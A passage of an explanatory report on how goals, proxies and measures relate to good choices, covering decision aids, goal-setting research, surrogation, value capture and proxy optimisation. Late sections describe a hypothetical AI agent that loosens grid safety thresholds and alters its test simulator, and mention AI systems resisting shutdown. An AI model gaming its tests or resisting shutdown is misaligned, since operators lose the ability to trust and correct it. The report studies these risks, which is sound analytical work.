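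Skalse and colleagues point out that accuracy on a set of test examples gives no such guarantee, because optimising a reward leads to situations unlike the examples. But their own measure requires the true reward, which people usually don't know, so it is most useful for testing methods on problems where researchers do know it. The household has the same difficulty with ε, because it would need to know its goal exactly to calculate how far its score is from that goal.

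Regret therefore depends mainly on ranking the options correctly and avoiding large errors, especially among those a search is likely to put at the top. Adding a decimal place to the weights, or being more accurate about mediocre flats that nobody will choose, helps little. Defining the goal first reduces the possible regret if it brings in a forgotten objective or exposes a terrible option with a high score.

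### Do people choose what they say they want?

Experiments on people need a measure of how good their choices are. Medical researchers often use *values congruence*, which is whether patients choose the option that fits what they say matters to them. A patient with prostate cancer, for example, may care most about living longer or about avoiding side effects, and the treatments differ on both.

Patient decision aids are booklets, videos or websites that describe the options, with their benefits and harms, and help people clarify what they value. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), a review by the medical research organisation Cochrane, covers 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants. In the 21 trials that measured whether people made an informed choice that matched their values, those with a decision aid were 1.75 times as likely to do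 so as those with usual care (95% confidence interval 1.44 to 2.13).

Better information may explain much of this. Decision aids also raised knowledge test scores by about 12 points out of 100, and a patient who doesn't know that a treatment causes incontinence can't choose well, however clear their goal is.

Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues (2021), in *Clarifying Values*, separated the two by reviewing randomised trials of exercises that help people work out what matters to them, such as ranking the features of a treatment, listing pros and cons, or sharing out points. Across 11 trials, the exercises reduced the share of choices that conflicted with people's stated values by 4 percentage points (confidence interval 2 to 6). This effect is small, equal to one fewer conflicting choice for every 25 people who do an exercise. Many of the trials used hypothetical decisions.

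The most effective type was multicriteria decision analysis, in which people rate how much each feature matters and a program calculates which option fits best. The household used much the same method. However, the comparison favours multicriteria decision analysis, because the program tells people which option matches their answers and the researchers then count how many people chose a matching option. Witteman and colleagues acknowledge that this similarity may explain the result. Scoring everyone's choices against written lists of goals has a version of the same problem.

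Making a choice that better matches their values does not always make people feel clearer about what they want. Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues (2024), in *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid*, tested an exercise that asks people to rate combinations of features and adapts later questions to their earlier answers. The exercise improved this match (values congruence), but patients felt no clearer about their values and no less torn about the decision.

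The exercises also test only part of the advice to define goals first. Most give people a ready-made list of features to rate or rank, so they help people set weights more than find forgotten objectives. Witteman and colleagues warn that such a list may leave patients no room to add to it. By the bound above, forgetting an objective is often a worse mistake than misjudging a weight.

### Do they regret it less?

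Researchers usually measure felt regret with the Decision Regret Scale, a short questionnaire on, for example, whether people would make the same choice again. In the Cochrane review, 22 trials with 3,707 participants compared regret after a decision aid with regret after usual care. Regret averaged 1.23 points lower with the decision aids, on a scale normally scored from 0 to 100. The confidence interval runs from 3.05 points lower to 0.59 points higher. The review rates this as high-certainty evidence of no difference.

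The same review found that decision aids left people feeling better informed and clearer about their values. So people can feel clearer when they decide and still regret the decision just as much.

Two narrower reviews also found no benefit. *Assessing the Content and Effect of Web-Based Decision Aids*, which covers breast reconstruction after a mastectomy, found low-certainty evidence that the aids had no effect on regret. *Impact of Online Interactive Decision Tools on Women's Decision-Making* found a single trial that measured regret about a breast cancer screening decision, and it showed no significant difference.

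Trials of the clarification exercises alone have had more mixed results. Witteman and colleagues describe five trials that measured regret, but they did not combine the results.

| Decision | Participants | Effect of the exercise on felt regret |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment for early prostate cancer | 156 | Lower, but only after more than a year |
| Treatment for early prostate cancer | 743 | Lower |
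| Enrolling a newborn in a genetic screening study | 1,000 | Lower |
| Treatment for abnormal uterine bleeding | 374 | No reduction |
| Testing during pregnancy | 710 | No change |

The newborn study is weak evidence about real choices. Its participants were expecting a baby or planning to have one, so most of them were judging a decision they had not yet carried out.

The smallest trial is the most informative about timing. In *The Impact of Explicit Values Clarification Exercises in a Patient Decision Aid*, Feldman-Stewart, Tong and colleagues (2012) gave all 156 men the same computerised information about their treatment options. They randomly assigned 81 of the men to also rank the features that affected their decision and then adjust bars to show how much each one mattered. This is a good test of defining a goal because both groups had the same facts.

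*The Impact of Values Clarification in a Decision Aid*, a conference report by Feldman-Stewart, Brundage and colleagues (2010), gives average regret scores on a scale from 5 to 25. At the three-month follow-up, regret was 7.2 with the exercises and 7.7 without, a difference that could easily be chance. After more than a year, it was 7.2 with the exercises and 8.5 without, a difference equivalent to about 6.5 points on a 100-point scale.

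If benefits take a year to appear, trials with short follow-ups will miss them. But the p-value was 0.047, only just below the usual threshold of 0.05, and the trial measured several outcomes at several times, which made a chance difference more likely. The men who did the exercises were also more likely to be married (86%, compared with 72%), and a spouse may affect how a man feels about his treatment a year later.

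Patients in both groups reported little regret, so there was not much for an exercise to reduce. The exercises may also change too few decisions to affect an average. If an exercise led 4 people in 100 to a better-matched choice, and each of them felt 25 points less regret as a result, the group's average would fall by only 1 point. A difference that small is well within the Cochrane interval, so the trials rule out a large average benefit but not a substantial benefit for a few people.

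Observational studies can make the case for defining the goal first look stronger than it is. In *More primary care patients regret health decisions if they experienced decisional conflict*, Becerra-Perez, Menear and colleagues (2016) followed 258 Canadian patients for two weeks. Patients who had felt torn during the consultation were more likely to regret their decision. But resolving the conflict may not prevent the regret, since decision aids reduce parts of that conflict, such as feeling uninformed or unclear about one's values, without reducing regret on average. Perhaps hard decisions cause both the conflict and the regret.

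### Putting a preference into words

Some experiments suggest that thinking about one's preferences can make a choice worse. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) showed 43 female students five posters, two of paintings by Monet and Van Gogh and three humorous ones, including one of a cat on a rope. They randomly assigned 22 of the students to write down why they liked or disliked each poster. The others wrote about their studies and career plans. All of them then rated the posters and chose one to take home, with nobody watching.

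Of the students who had written about their studies and plans, 95% took a painting, compared with 64% of those who had analysed their reasons. About 25 days later, an experimenter phoned to ask whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it, how much they liked it, and how much they would sell it for. On a standardised average of the answers, the students who had analysed their reasons scored −0.26 and the others 0.26. The confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the reported statistics, is roughly 0.1 to 1.0, so the true effect could be slight or large.

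Wilson and colleagues think the students wrote down what was easy to say, and it is easier to explain why a cat on a rope is funny than what is good about a Monet. On average, the students gave 1.95 reasons for liking each humorous poster and 0.92 for disliking it, although hardly anyone in the other group chose a humorous poster. Their ratings then closely followed their written reasons. Over the next few weeks, they presumably forgot the reasons and their usual taste returned.

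On this account, the students' written reasons were a proxy that left out whatever they could not put into words. The effect seemed strongest among students who had taken few art courses, but the evidence for that difference is weak.

A change of taste doesn't explain one result well. Among students who took a painting, those who had analysed their reasons were also less satisfied (−0.10, compared with 0.23), even though they had made the same kind of choice as the other group. The numbers are small, and the students sorted themselves into these groups by their choices. But analysing a preference might take some of the pleasure out of it, whichever poster a person picks.

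The students in the experiment explained their reactions to posters already in front of them. Nobody asked what they wanted a poster for, so the experiment does not test whether defining a goal first reduces regret. A student who had first written "something I will still like in a year" might have been less tempted by the cat poster.

Two earlier experiments are closer to the household's method. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) asked 49 students to rate strawberry jams, and those who analysed their reasons agreed less with expert tasters. They then asked 243 students to choose college courses. Some analysed their reasons, while others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less than those of students who did neither. Wilson and Schooler suggest that judging many attributes makes the options look more alike.

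That counts against scoring every attribute. It counts less against choosing a few fundamental objectives first, because a person who evaluates every attribute has not decided which ones matter. The "expert opinion" on courses also came from other students' evaluations, and someone can have good reasons to want an unpopular course. Wilson and colleagues recognised this weakness, so they measured the students' own satisfaction in the poster study.

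These experiments support one another, but they come from the same research group, so they don't independently replicate the poster result. Forty phone calls are also a small basis for a general rule about introspection. Wilson and colleagues say they are not attacking self-reflection in general. They cite evidence that people can concentrate on how they feel without harm, as long as they don't try to explain why they feel that way. They also expect explaining to do little harm with something like a can opener, because the reasons people give for liking one are probably the real ones.

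A flat has some of both. The household can say exactly why it wants a lower rent, but may find it much harder to say why one kitchen is pleasant to sit in and another isn't.

### Looking for the best job

Iyengar, Wells and Schwartz, in *Doing Better but Feeling Worse* (2006), followed students from 11 American colleges and universities through their final-year job search. At the start, 548 students completed a questionnaire that measured how far they were *maximisers*, who look for the best option, or *satisficers*, who stop at one that is good enough. One item asked whether they often checked other radio stations even when they were fairly happy with what was playing.

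Maximisers found jobs with an average starting salary of $44,515, 20% more than the $37,085 average for satisficers. Yet they were less satisfied with the jobs they had accepted, averaging 7.02 on a nine-point scale while satisficers averaged 7.58. They also felt worse during the search, fantasised more about other jobs and wished more strongly that they had pursued more options. The last two differences statistically accounted for their lower satisfaction.

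The study can't show that looking for the best job made the students unhappy, because nobody assigned them to search in a particular way. Iyengar and colleagues adjusted for grades and university rank, and the gap in satisfaction remained after they adjusted for salary, but other differences between the students could still explain it. The results on salary and satisfaction also rest on only about 125 students, who reported their satisfaction before they started work.

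The study also does not show that the maximisers chose better by their own goals. *Maximizers versus satisficers* suggests that trying to get the best may lead people to focus on salary, because it is easy to compare, and neglect other things that make a job satisfying. If so, the maximisers did better on a proxy and may have had good reason to be less satisfied. Iyengar and colleagues also found that maximisers relied more on outside influences, such as rankings and what their friends were doing. Someone with a clear list of their own objectives might rely on these less.

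The study is therefore evidence about exhaustive search, or about people who search that way. Someone can define a goal carefully and then accept the first option that meets it, or look at hundreds of jobs without deciding what they want from one.

Other researchers have repeatedly found a link between maximising and dissatisfaction, but it depends on the questionnaire. *Maximizing as a predictor of job satisfaction and performance* reports that many studies using the original scale found maximisers were less satisfied with their lives. That scale includes items about finding decisions difficult, such as struggling to find clothes one really loves, so a high score may partly measure how unpleasant someone finds choosing. *Are maximizers really unhappy?* used a different scale and found no relation between maximising and life satisfaction. *Maximizers Abandon More Before Decisions, Regret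 More After Decisions* (2025) used shopping records from Taobao, a large Chinese online marketplace, instead of questionnaires about maximising, and also found more regret among maximisers. This supports the link in a different setting, but it is still a correlation.

Another study of job seekers raises the possibility that a written goal could prevent regrettable choices but make people feel more regret. *Positive Illusions* (2005) followed two groups of graduating students for a year each and found that they believed their preferences had been more consistent than they were. Those with this illusion felt better during the search, were more satisfied with the outcome and received more job offers. A list of objectives written in October would make the illusion harder to keep up in May. The list might help a student notice that a well-paid job offers nothing else they had wanted, but it would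 also remind them of what they had given up.

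## Can a goal be defined too precisely or too early?

A student who feels worse about a job because of an old list may still have chosen the right job. Some critics go further and claim that setting a clear goal in advance can lead to worse results. The best-known dispute over this claim is in management research, which also has some of the strongest evidence for clear goals.

### Specific goals and better performance

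In management research, a *specific goal* is a stated level of performance, such as 40 sales a month. It usually covers only part of what a manager wants, so in this report's terms it is closer to a target than a goal.

The psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham spent decades comparing people who had specific, difficult goals with people told only to do their best. In *Building a Practically Useful Theory of Goal Setting and Task Motivation* (2002), they report that the specific, difficult goals improved performance by 0.42 to 0.80 standard deviations, depending on the meta-analysis. Their explanation is that "do your best" sets no outside standard, so people can be satisfied with a wide range of results.

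In 1975, Latham and Baldes published a field study of logging-truck drivers who had been carrying about 60% of the legal maximum weight. The company asked them to aim for 94% and offered no bonus. Within a few months, the average load was above 90%. The study had no comparison group, but such a large jump is unlikely to be due to chance.

A specific goal suited the trucks unusually well because fuller trucks were nearly all the company wanted from loading, and the law already prohibited overfilling them. Locke and Latham also limit their claim to people who are committed to the goal, able to reach it and free of conflicting goals. The last condition excludes many decisions, such as the household's choice of flat, because the household wants both a low rent and a short commute and most flats offer only one.

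### What a specific goal leaves out

In *Goals Gone Wild*, Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues (2009) accept that specific goals can improve performance, but argue that managers set them too freely and researchers seldom look for side effects. They compare goal setting to a prescription drug and offer a warning label for it.

Their most direct evidence on attention is a 1990 experiment by Staw and Boettger. Students proofread a paragraph containing grammatical mistakes and blatant errors of content, supposedly for a brochure about their business college. Those simply told to do their best were more likely to correct both kinds of error than those given a specific goal to correct either the grammar or the content.

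Each specific goal was incomplete as well as precise, so this does not quite show that precision does harm. A fairer test would give some students the specific goal of correcting both. "Do your best" probably worked well because the students already knew what a good brochure looks like, just as Bob knew to suggest a taxi or a train.

Adding the missing goal may not help much, though, if both goals are difficult. In a stock-picking task, Gilliland and Landis (1992) gave participants goals for both quality and quantity. When both were difficult, participants sacrificed quality to meet the quantity goal.

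A specific goal can also lead people to treat results as either success or failure, even when they are a matter of degree. Suppose a saleswoman has a goal of 100 sales this month and must choose between two plans. The safe one will bring in 90 sales. The risky one has an even chance of bringing in 100 or none, so it averages only 50. If she cares only about reaching 100, she will take the risky plan, because the safe one can't get her there. For the same reason, she has little motive to keep selling after the hundredth sale and a strong motive to lie if she ends the month on 98.

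Experiments support two of these predictions. Ordóñez and colleagues cite work by Larrick, Heath and Wu in which people with specific, challenging goals chose riskier gambles. In a 2004 experiment by Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma, people with such goals were more likely to overstate their results, especially if they had fallen just short of them.

The evidence that people stop once they reach a goal is weaker. Ordóñez and colleagues rely on a 1997 study of New York taxi drivers, who seemed to go home once they had earned a set amount for the day, and so left early when it rained and business was good. In *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain* (2015), the economist Henry Farber examined records of New York taxi trips from 2009 to 2013 and found that drivers tended to work more when they could earn more, and that rain did not raise their hourly earnings.

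Ordóñez and colleagues also describe the Ford Pinto. In the late 1960s, Ford set out to build a car that would weigh under 2,000 pounds, cost under $2,000 and be on sale in 1970. To meet the deadline, managers signed off on safety checks that nobody had carried out, and the Pinto could catch fire when hit from behind. According to *Goals Gone Wild*, Ford then calculated that lawsuits would cost less than a repair. The legal scholar Gary Schwartz disputed this claim in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). He pointed out that Ford had prepared the calculation for a federal regulator, and that it concerned fires after rollovers in American cars generally. The case does show that Ford's goals omitted safety, but nobody knows whether vaguer goals would have produced a safer car.

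Locke and Latham replied in the same year with *Has Goal Setting Gone Wild, or Have Its Attackers Abandoned Good Scholarship?* They accused the critics of treating anecdotes as evidence, and asked about the cheating experiment, "fair enough, but is this a typical finding?" They also pointed out that they had been among the first to warn managers about the dangers of goals. For complex tasks, they had already recommended *learning goals*, such as finding five ways to do a job, instead of a target level of performance. Ordóñez and colleagues answered in *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild* (2009) that the finding was untypical because experiments on goal setting had rarely given people a chance to cheat.

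That answer is good for neglect as well as cheating. Most of the experiments behind the average gains used simple tasks with one clear measure, such as the number of anagrams solved, so they could hardly have detected harm to anything else. This shows that the side effects are poorly measured, but not that they are common. The hospital studies, which looked for neglected work, found less of it than the critics would expect.

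### When a measure replaces the strategy

The saleswoman may know that her employer wants more from her than 100 sales. *Surrogation* happens when people lose sight of the difference between a measure and what it stands for. For example, a manager whose job is to keep customers satisfied may come to think of the survey score as customer satisfaction itself.

In *Lost in Translation*, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) explain surrogation as *attribute substitution*, in which people unconsciously answer an easier question in place of a hard one. For example, it is hard to tell whether customers are satisfied but easy to see whether their satisfaction score went up. In two experiments, managers whose pay depended on a single measure of a strategic aim surrogated more than managers whose pay depended on several measures of the same aim.

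Pay makes such results hard to interpret, because someone who maximises a measure may just want the money. Akinyele (2019), in *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, asked 80 people online to imagine running a city's water treatment plant. They chose among nine ways to cut costs, all of which kept water quality within the acceptable range but possibly had hidden drawbacks. Half received fixed pay and half received a bonus of 20% of the savings. On a nine-point scale, where a higher number meant more surrogation, the average choice was 4.56 with fixed pay and 6.98 with the bonus. Akinyele treats the difference as surrogation, but people who still had water quality in mind could have made the same choices to earn the bonus.

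In experiments by Choi and colleagues, participants still tended to surrogate, or treat the measure as the aim, after the incentive was removed, and even when maximising the measure cost them money. *Surrogation*, a later study, found that a measure can have this effect with no pay attached to it, and that surrogating takes less mental effort than keeping the measure and the aim apart.

*Don't Let Metrics Critics Undermine Your Business*, a defence of metrics published in MIT Sloan Management Review, compares blaming metrics for bad management to blaming speedometers for drunk driving. The comparison would be fair if metrics only gave people information. But if the mere presence of a measure makes people lose sight of what it stands for, the dashboard's designer is partly responsible.

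The defence is more convincing for outright fraud. Michael Harris and Bill Tayler have used surrogation to explain the scandal at Wells Fargo, an American bank. The bank wanted long-term relationships with its customers and measured them by the number of products each customer held. Employees opened accounts without customers' knowledge, and they must have realised that this brought the customers no closer to the bank. Surrogation could explain why executives kept pushing for more products per customer, but pressure to meet sales quotas better explains what the employees did.

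In the follow-up study *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement*, Choi and colleagues found that managers surrogated less if they had chosen the strategy themselves. Taking part in the deliberations without making the choice did not reduce surrogation. So a household that writes its own list may be less likely to confuse the score with the goal than one that uses a relocation company's form.

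Flexible measures may also help, because a company that expects to change its measures has more reason to keep asking what they are for. *Reducing Strategy Surrogation* (2023) tested flexible measurement systems for product innovation. UNSW BusinessThink's *How organisations can tackle unconscious bias in decision-making* gives the example of a car company that measures innovation by counting the new features in each model. Its engineers may keep adding gadgets and neglect other kinds of innovation.

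### Value capture

A reminder of what the measure stands for might correct the mistake of a manager who surrogates. *Value Capture* (2024), by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, describes a change that a reminder would not reverse, because the person's values have changed. People start with rich and subtle values, then enter a setting that offers a simplified, usually numerical, version of them, which comes to dominate their reasoning. For example, someone might buy a step counter to get healthier and end up caring about steps.

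Nguyen argues that for a number to be useful to an institution, people in many places must be able to record it in the same way and understand it without knowing the local circumstances, so it has to leave those circumstances out. This simplicity also attracts individuals, because a number is easier to compare and to defend to other people than a subtle value. But a person who adopts the institution's version of a value gives up the chance to fit it to their own character and situation. Nguyen compares this to buying clothes off the rack instead of having them tailored.

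One of his examples comes from research by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder on American law schools. Schools used to emphasise different missions, so applicants had to think about what kind of legal education they wanted. Once a magazine ranked the schools, many applicants assumed the best school was the highest-ranked one that would admit them.

Value capture poses a problem for any account of regret. Suppose an applicant originally values a school with a good legal aid clinic at 80 and a higher-ranked one at 55. If she now cares only about rank and goes to the higher-ranked school, her regret is 25 by her original values but zero by her new ones. She will probably feel no regret either, so neither a calculation from her current values nor a questionnaire would show a loss. Calling the outcome a loss means giving her earlier values some authority over her present ones.

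A precise, ready-made goal can still be good for the person who adopts it. Someone may start running to improve a number on a watch and come to love running. People may also decide, on reflection, that a ready-made value suits them, while a vague wish to be healthy may never lead anyone to exercise. Nguyen's argument against borrowed values is strongest when people never consider whether those values suit them. His examples make this easy to recognise, but they cannot show how often it happens.

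In *The Score* (2026), Nguyen asks why scoring systems are so enjoyable in games and so deadening in schools and workplaces. Part of the difference is that players can stop caring about the score when the game ends. A board game player can care intensely about collecting wooden sheep for an evening, then put them back in the box. Applicants and employees can't ignore a ranking so easily, because other people keep using it to judge them.

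It still helps to think clearly about what one wants. An applicant who writes down her own reasons for studying law before she looks at a ranking is partly protected from its influence, for much the same reason that Bond and colleagues recommend starting with a blank page.

### Learning what one wants by acting

In *Bounded Rationality, Ambiguity, and the Engineering of Choice* (1978), the organisation theorist James March argued that a choice involves two guesses, one about what an action will lead to and another about how much the person will like the result when it arrives. Theorists of choice study the first guess closely but usually avoid the second by assuming that preferences are stable, consistent and precise. March thought that real preferences are often none of these, and that leaving them vague can be sensible. People develop their tastes partly through what they do, so a precise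 goal commits them to a guess about what they will want later.

Part of this problem is ordinary uncertainty, which a trial can reduce. Suppose the household doesn't know whether it will enjoy living in the city centre. If it will, a central flat is worth 80 and a suburban one 50. If it won't, the central flat is worth 40 and the suburban one 70. The two cases are equally likely, so signing a two-year lease on either flat gives an average value of 60. If the household instead rents in the centre for three months and then picks the flat that suits it, the remaining 21 months are worth 75 on average. The average over the two years is

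(3 × 60 + 21 × 75) / 24 ≈ 73.

The trial adds about 13 points, minus the cost of moving, which the household will have to do half the time.

A written goal makes such a trial more informative. If the household has written that it wants to be near cafés and then never goes to one, it can cross cafés off the list. Without a record, it might forget it had wanted them, much like the job seekers in *Positive Illusions*. So the usual reply to March, that people can always revise a stated goal, is correct but incomplete.

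It doesn't address the harder part of his argument, that acting changes what people want. If three months in the centre would make almost anyone prefer the city, and three months in the suburbs would make almost anyone prefer the suburbs, the household will want to stay wherever it tries living. The trial then doesn't reveal a preference the household already had, and neither flat is clearly the right choice. Becoming a parent or changing religion raises the same problem with much more at stake. A person can still ask which set of tastes they would rather have, but a list of what they want now may not answer that.

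### Obliquity

In *Obliquity* (2010), the economist John Kay argues that people are often more likely to reach their goals if they aim at something else, because the world is too complicated to calculate a direct route and because they learn more about their goals on the way. One of his main examples is ICI, a British chemical company that used to describe its purpose as the responsible application of chemistry. In the 1990s it announced that its objective was to maximise value for shareholders. Its share price peaked in 1997 and then fell sharply, and a Dutch rival bought the company in 2008.

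The ICI case is weak evidence. The company had also split off its valuable pharmaceuticals business in 1993, which made it a very different firm. And a struggling company may start to talk about shareholders because investors are already unhappy, in which case the decline would have led to the new objective.

A better test concerns happiness. In *Can Seeking Happiness Make People Unhappy?* (Mauss, Tamir and colleagues, 2011), some women read an article about the benefits of happiness before watching a film. They got less pleasure from a happy film than women who had not read the article, apparently because they were disappointed with how they felt. The article did not affect reactions to a sad film. The experiment was small and measured only a brief mood, but it suggests that wanting a feeling can interfere with having it.

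Decision analysts can accommodate most of Kay's argument by distinguishing fundamental objectives from means objectives. If a company makes the most money by concentrating on good chemistry, profit is the fundamental objective and good chemistry is a means objective. The directors still need to know that they want profit. Otherwise they could not tell whether the indirect approach was working.

This reply fails when the means works only for people who value it for its own sake. Friendship is an example, since few people warm to someone who is kind to them in order to be less lonely. A person can know that they want to be less lonely and still do better by not thinking about that goal while they are with friends.

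### Accounts, numbers and revisions

Much of this dispute arises because "precise goal" can mean either a precise target or a precise account of what is wanted. Ordóñez and colleagues recount that in 2002, when General Motors had 28.2% of the American market for cars and light trucks, its executives set a goal of 29% and wore pins with the number 29 on them. To reach it, the company expanded its interest-free loans and no-deposit offers, although it was losing money on the cars. The target was precise, but it captured almost nothing of what the company wanted. A precise account of the goal would have included profit, the money needed to develop new models, and how much of either the company would give up for a larger share. Such an account could be precise without containing a target.

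Some definitions are also harder to change than others. The household's list is *provisional*, because either partner can reopen it after a viewing. A bonus scheme is *binding* on the people who work under it, even if they can all see what is wrong with it.

Given these distinctions, the surrogation objection applies mainly to numbers. A survey score is much easier to mistake for satisfied customers than a paragraph about what customers need. Value capture is also mostly a danger with numbers that other people keep using, although a person could become just as attached to their own list if they never reread it.

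A written account of a goal can also narrow attention. Staw and Boettger's students had instructions in words, which still drew their attention away from whatever the instructions did not mention. A fuller account reduces this danger, but it can also lead people to think wrongly that it is complete, as Bond and colleagues' students did with their lists.

March's objection is decisive against binding definitions in unfamiliar situations, where the first guess about what someone will like is probably poor. It is much weaker against provisional definitions, except when the choice itself will change the person's tastes. Kay's objection still holds for happiness, friendship and perhaps a few other things that suffer when people aim at them. A more accurate or more flexible definition would not help in those cases, because the harm comes from aiming at the goal.

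Provisional definitions have a drawback too. Specific goals work partly because people commit to them, and a driver who could lower the 94% target whenever loading was tiresome would soon be back at 60%. The household faces a similar temptation when a flat that both partners love at first sight gets a low score. To guard against it, they can agree beforehand on what would justify changing the list, such as realising that they had forgotten about the piano, and rule out changes made just so a particular flat wins.

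## What can be done when the goal cannot be fully written down?

The household can keep revising its list, but no list will include everything it cares about in a home. Neth sees this as a dilemma for anyone who wants to apply decision theory, because they have to supply a utility function to maximise. A *broad* utility function depends on enough features of the world that it could plausibly capture the goal, but on too many for anyone to write down. A *narrow* one, such as income or commuting time, is easy to write down, but maximising it pushes everything it omits to the minimum. Neth thinks the dilemma applies to any attempt to make decisions by maximising a function, including cost-benefit analysis.

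One possible reply is that nobody needs to write down a utility function. If a person's preferences satisfy certain axioms, such as preferring A to C whenever they prefer A to B and B to C, theorems guarantee that the person chooses as if they were maximising some utility function. Neth answers that this gives very little guidance, because the utility function could be any function. For example, someone who always prefers the flat with the shorter commute satisfies the axiom above but still chooses the storeroom above the station.

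The dilemma is less severe than it sounds. A narrow utility function does the most harm when someone maximises it fully without changing it, and it may do a lot of good before that point. People can stop early, change the proxy as they go, search less hard or compare several proxies.

### Stopping when things get worse

One remedy, which Neth calls "chill optimization", is to choose the best available proxy, maximise it until things start getting worse, then stop and look for a better one. People can do this without measuring the goal, as long as they know whether they are getting closer to it.

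In the example of happiness and beauty, someone who starts at (2, 2) and maximises happiness sees the total rise from 4 to 6 before it falls. They have to notice the fall quickly, because by the time happiness reaches 4.2, beauty has dropped to 0.7 and the total to 4.9, and more than half of the gain is gone.

The damage often appears late. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for preventing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It also alters the simulator so its code keeps passing. Outages become rarer, and the operators may see only improvement until a catastrophic blackout.

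People may see that things are getting worse without knowing why. If a flood or a hostile competitor is responsible, stopping the optimisation means giving up a proxy that was helping.

Sometimes there is no good point at which to stop optimising a proxy. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a small artificial example with two proxies for the same true reward. Optimising the first raised the true reward from 0.31 to about 0.67, then lowered it to 0.40. Optimising the second lowered the true reward from the start, because that proxy's worst error lay close to the system's ordinary behaviour. Even a tightly limited form of optimisation reduced it to about 0.04.

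People also need the power to stop the pursuit of a target. A government may have a legal duty to continue, and an AI system might resist being switched off. Neth mentions some evidence of such resistance in current language models, but says it is unclear how much of it is role-play.

Stopping therefore works best when effects appear quickly and people can reverse the decision. A shop can try longer opening hours for a month, but a household that has signed a two-year lease will learn about the noise too late to back out.

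### Changing the proxy

Instead of stopping, people can switch to a different proxy before the current one does harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give an exact rule for this. They define the *sensitivity* of a feature as

(value added by a little more of the feature) / (resources that the addition uses).

At any given point, it makes sense to move resources from features with low sensitivity to features with high sensitivity. The rule is to build a proxy from only the most and least sensitive features, optimise it while holding everything else fixed, then recalculate the sensitivities and repeat.

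In the website example, the limit applies to the squares of the four features, so increasing a feature from 9 to 10 uses many more resources than increasing it from 1 to 2. The lowest feature therefore always has the highest sensitivity. If the site starts with high community well-being and very little revenue, revenue has a higher sensitivity than well-being.

| Step | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Total |
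|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 16.0 |
| Optimise revenue and well-being | 6.4 | 3 | 3 | 6.4 | 18.8 |
| Optimise revenue and engagement quality | 5 | 5 | 3 | 6.4 | 19.4 |
| Optimise diversity and well-being | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20.0 |

Each proxy contains only two of the four features, yet the site reaches the best possible total. Any improvement in the proxy is an equal improvement in the goal while the other features stay fixed. The process ends when all the sensitivities are equal, because trading one feature for another would no longer help. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the rule leads to the best state under the compactness condition and some assumptions about the shape of the goal and the resource limit.

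They also offer a weaker rule for a machine that doesn't hold the other features fixed but wastes no resources. People give it a proxy made of the most sensitive features and replace the proxy before the machine has changed the world much. Each round improves the outcome, though the process may end short of the best state. The machine must also change the world slowly compared with how often people review its work. If it might waste resources, the only instruction that is safe in the worst case is to switch off at once.

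Neth objects that the rule requires people to measure what they could not measure in the first place. The first step in the table reduces well-being from 9 to 6.4. To know that this was a good trade, the designers would have had to measure well-being, which they had left out of their proxy because it was so hard to measure. To calculate a sensitivity, they would also need to know how the feature affects the goal, and if they knew all this, they would hardly need a proxy.

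The objection defeats the exact rule, but a rougher version needs much less information. Moving a small amount of resources from a less sensitive feature to a more sensitive one improves the result even if nobody knows exactly how sensitive either one is. The designers would only have to judge correctly that the site was short of revenue and had well-being to spare. People often judge such things, though probably least reliably for the features that are hardest to measure. Neth accepts that changing the proxy can sometimes prevent failure.

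Amazon did something similar when it expanded beyond books. Cedric Chin's Commoncog essay *Goodhart's Law Isn't as Useful as You Might Think* retells the story from a book by two former Amazon executives. The company wanted a better selection of products and told its retail teams to create more product pages. They added thousands, but sales did not rise, and some of the new products filled the warehouses because few people wanted them. Amazon then measured how often customers viewed the pages, later the percentage of views for which the product was in stock, and finally the percentage for which it was also ready for two-day delivery.

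Amazon could correct its measure because it could compare the measure with sales. Harm that did not reduce sales, such as exhaustion among warehouse staff, would not have led to a correction. Marklund and colleagues argue more generally that people can usually patch a reward to prevent any failure they have identified, but that there are far too many possible failures to identify them all beforehand.

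### Taking the first good option

The economist Herbert Simon used the word *satisficing* for choosing an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. The household could decide on a minimum score and take the first flat that reaches it.

This can work much better than a thorough search. In the earlier example of rare typing errors, a household that takes the highest-scoring of 2,500 flats gets one worth about 0.9 on average. If it instead takes the first flat that scores at least 2, it checks about 42 listings and gets one worth about 2.3. Only about 4% of the flats that reach this score are overrated.

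But the household has to choose a sensible minimum. If it sets the minimum at 4, about 97% of the flats that qualify will be overrated, because flats that are really that good are so rare. A minimum also won't help the household avoid a problem that most flats share and the score doesn't measure.

Satisficing can also make targets set for other people less harmful. *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) suggests that salespeople who earn a bonus for reaching a set number are less likely to steal credit from colleagues or annoy customers than those paid to sell as much as possible. But they may still cheat to reach the number, as the saleswoman who ends the month on 98 might. A limit can also turn into a target. An earlier version of the paper, *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020), describes rules on the maximum hours that airline crews can work. Airlines began to schedule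 crews as close to the limit as they could, so some crews may now be more overworked than before.

### Choosing at random from the top

A further problem with a satisficing machine is that the easiest way for it to reach its minimum might be to build another machine that maximises. Jessica Taylor proposed *quantilisers* partly to avoid this. A quantiliser starts with a trusted distribution of actions, such as what people normally do in that situation. It ranks them by the proxy and picks at random from the top fraction q, which is the top tenth when q = 0.1.

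If Bob had chosen this way from the travel plans assistants normally make, he might have booked a fairly fast train or taxi. He could not have chosen the skydiving, because it never appears among such plans. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the research institute where Taylor worked, applies the same argument to delegation. If building a maximiser is bizarre under the trusted distribution, a quantiliser is unlikely to build one.

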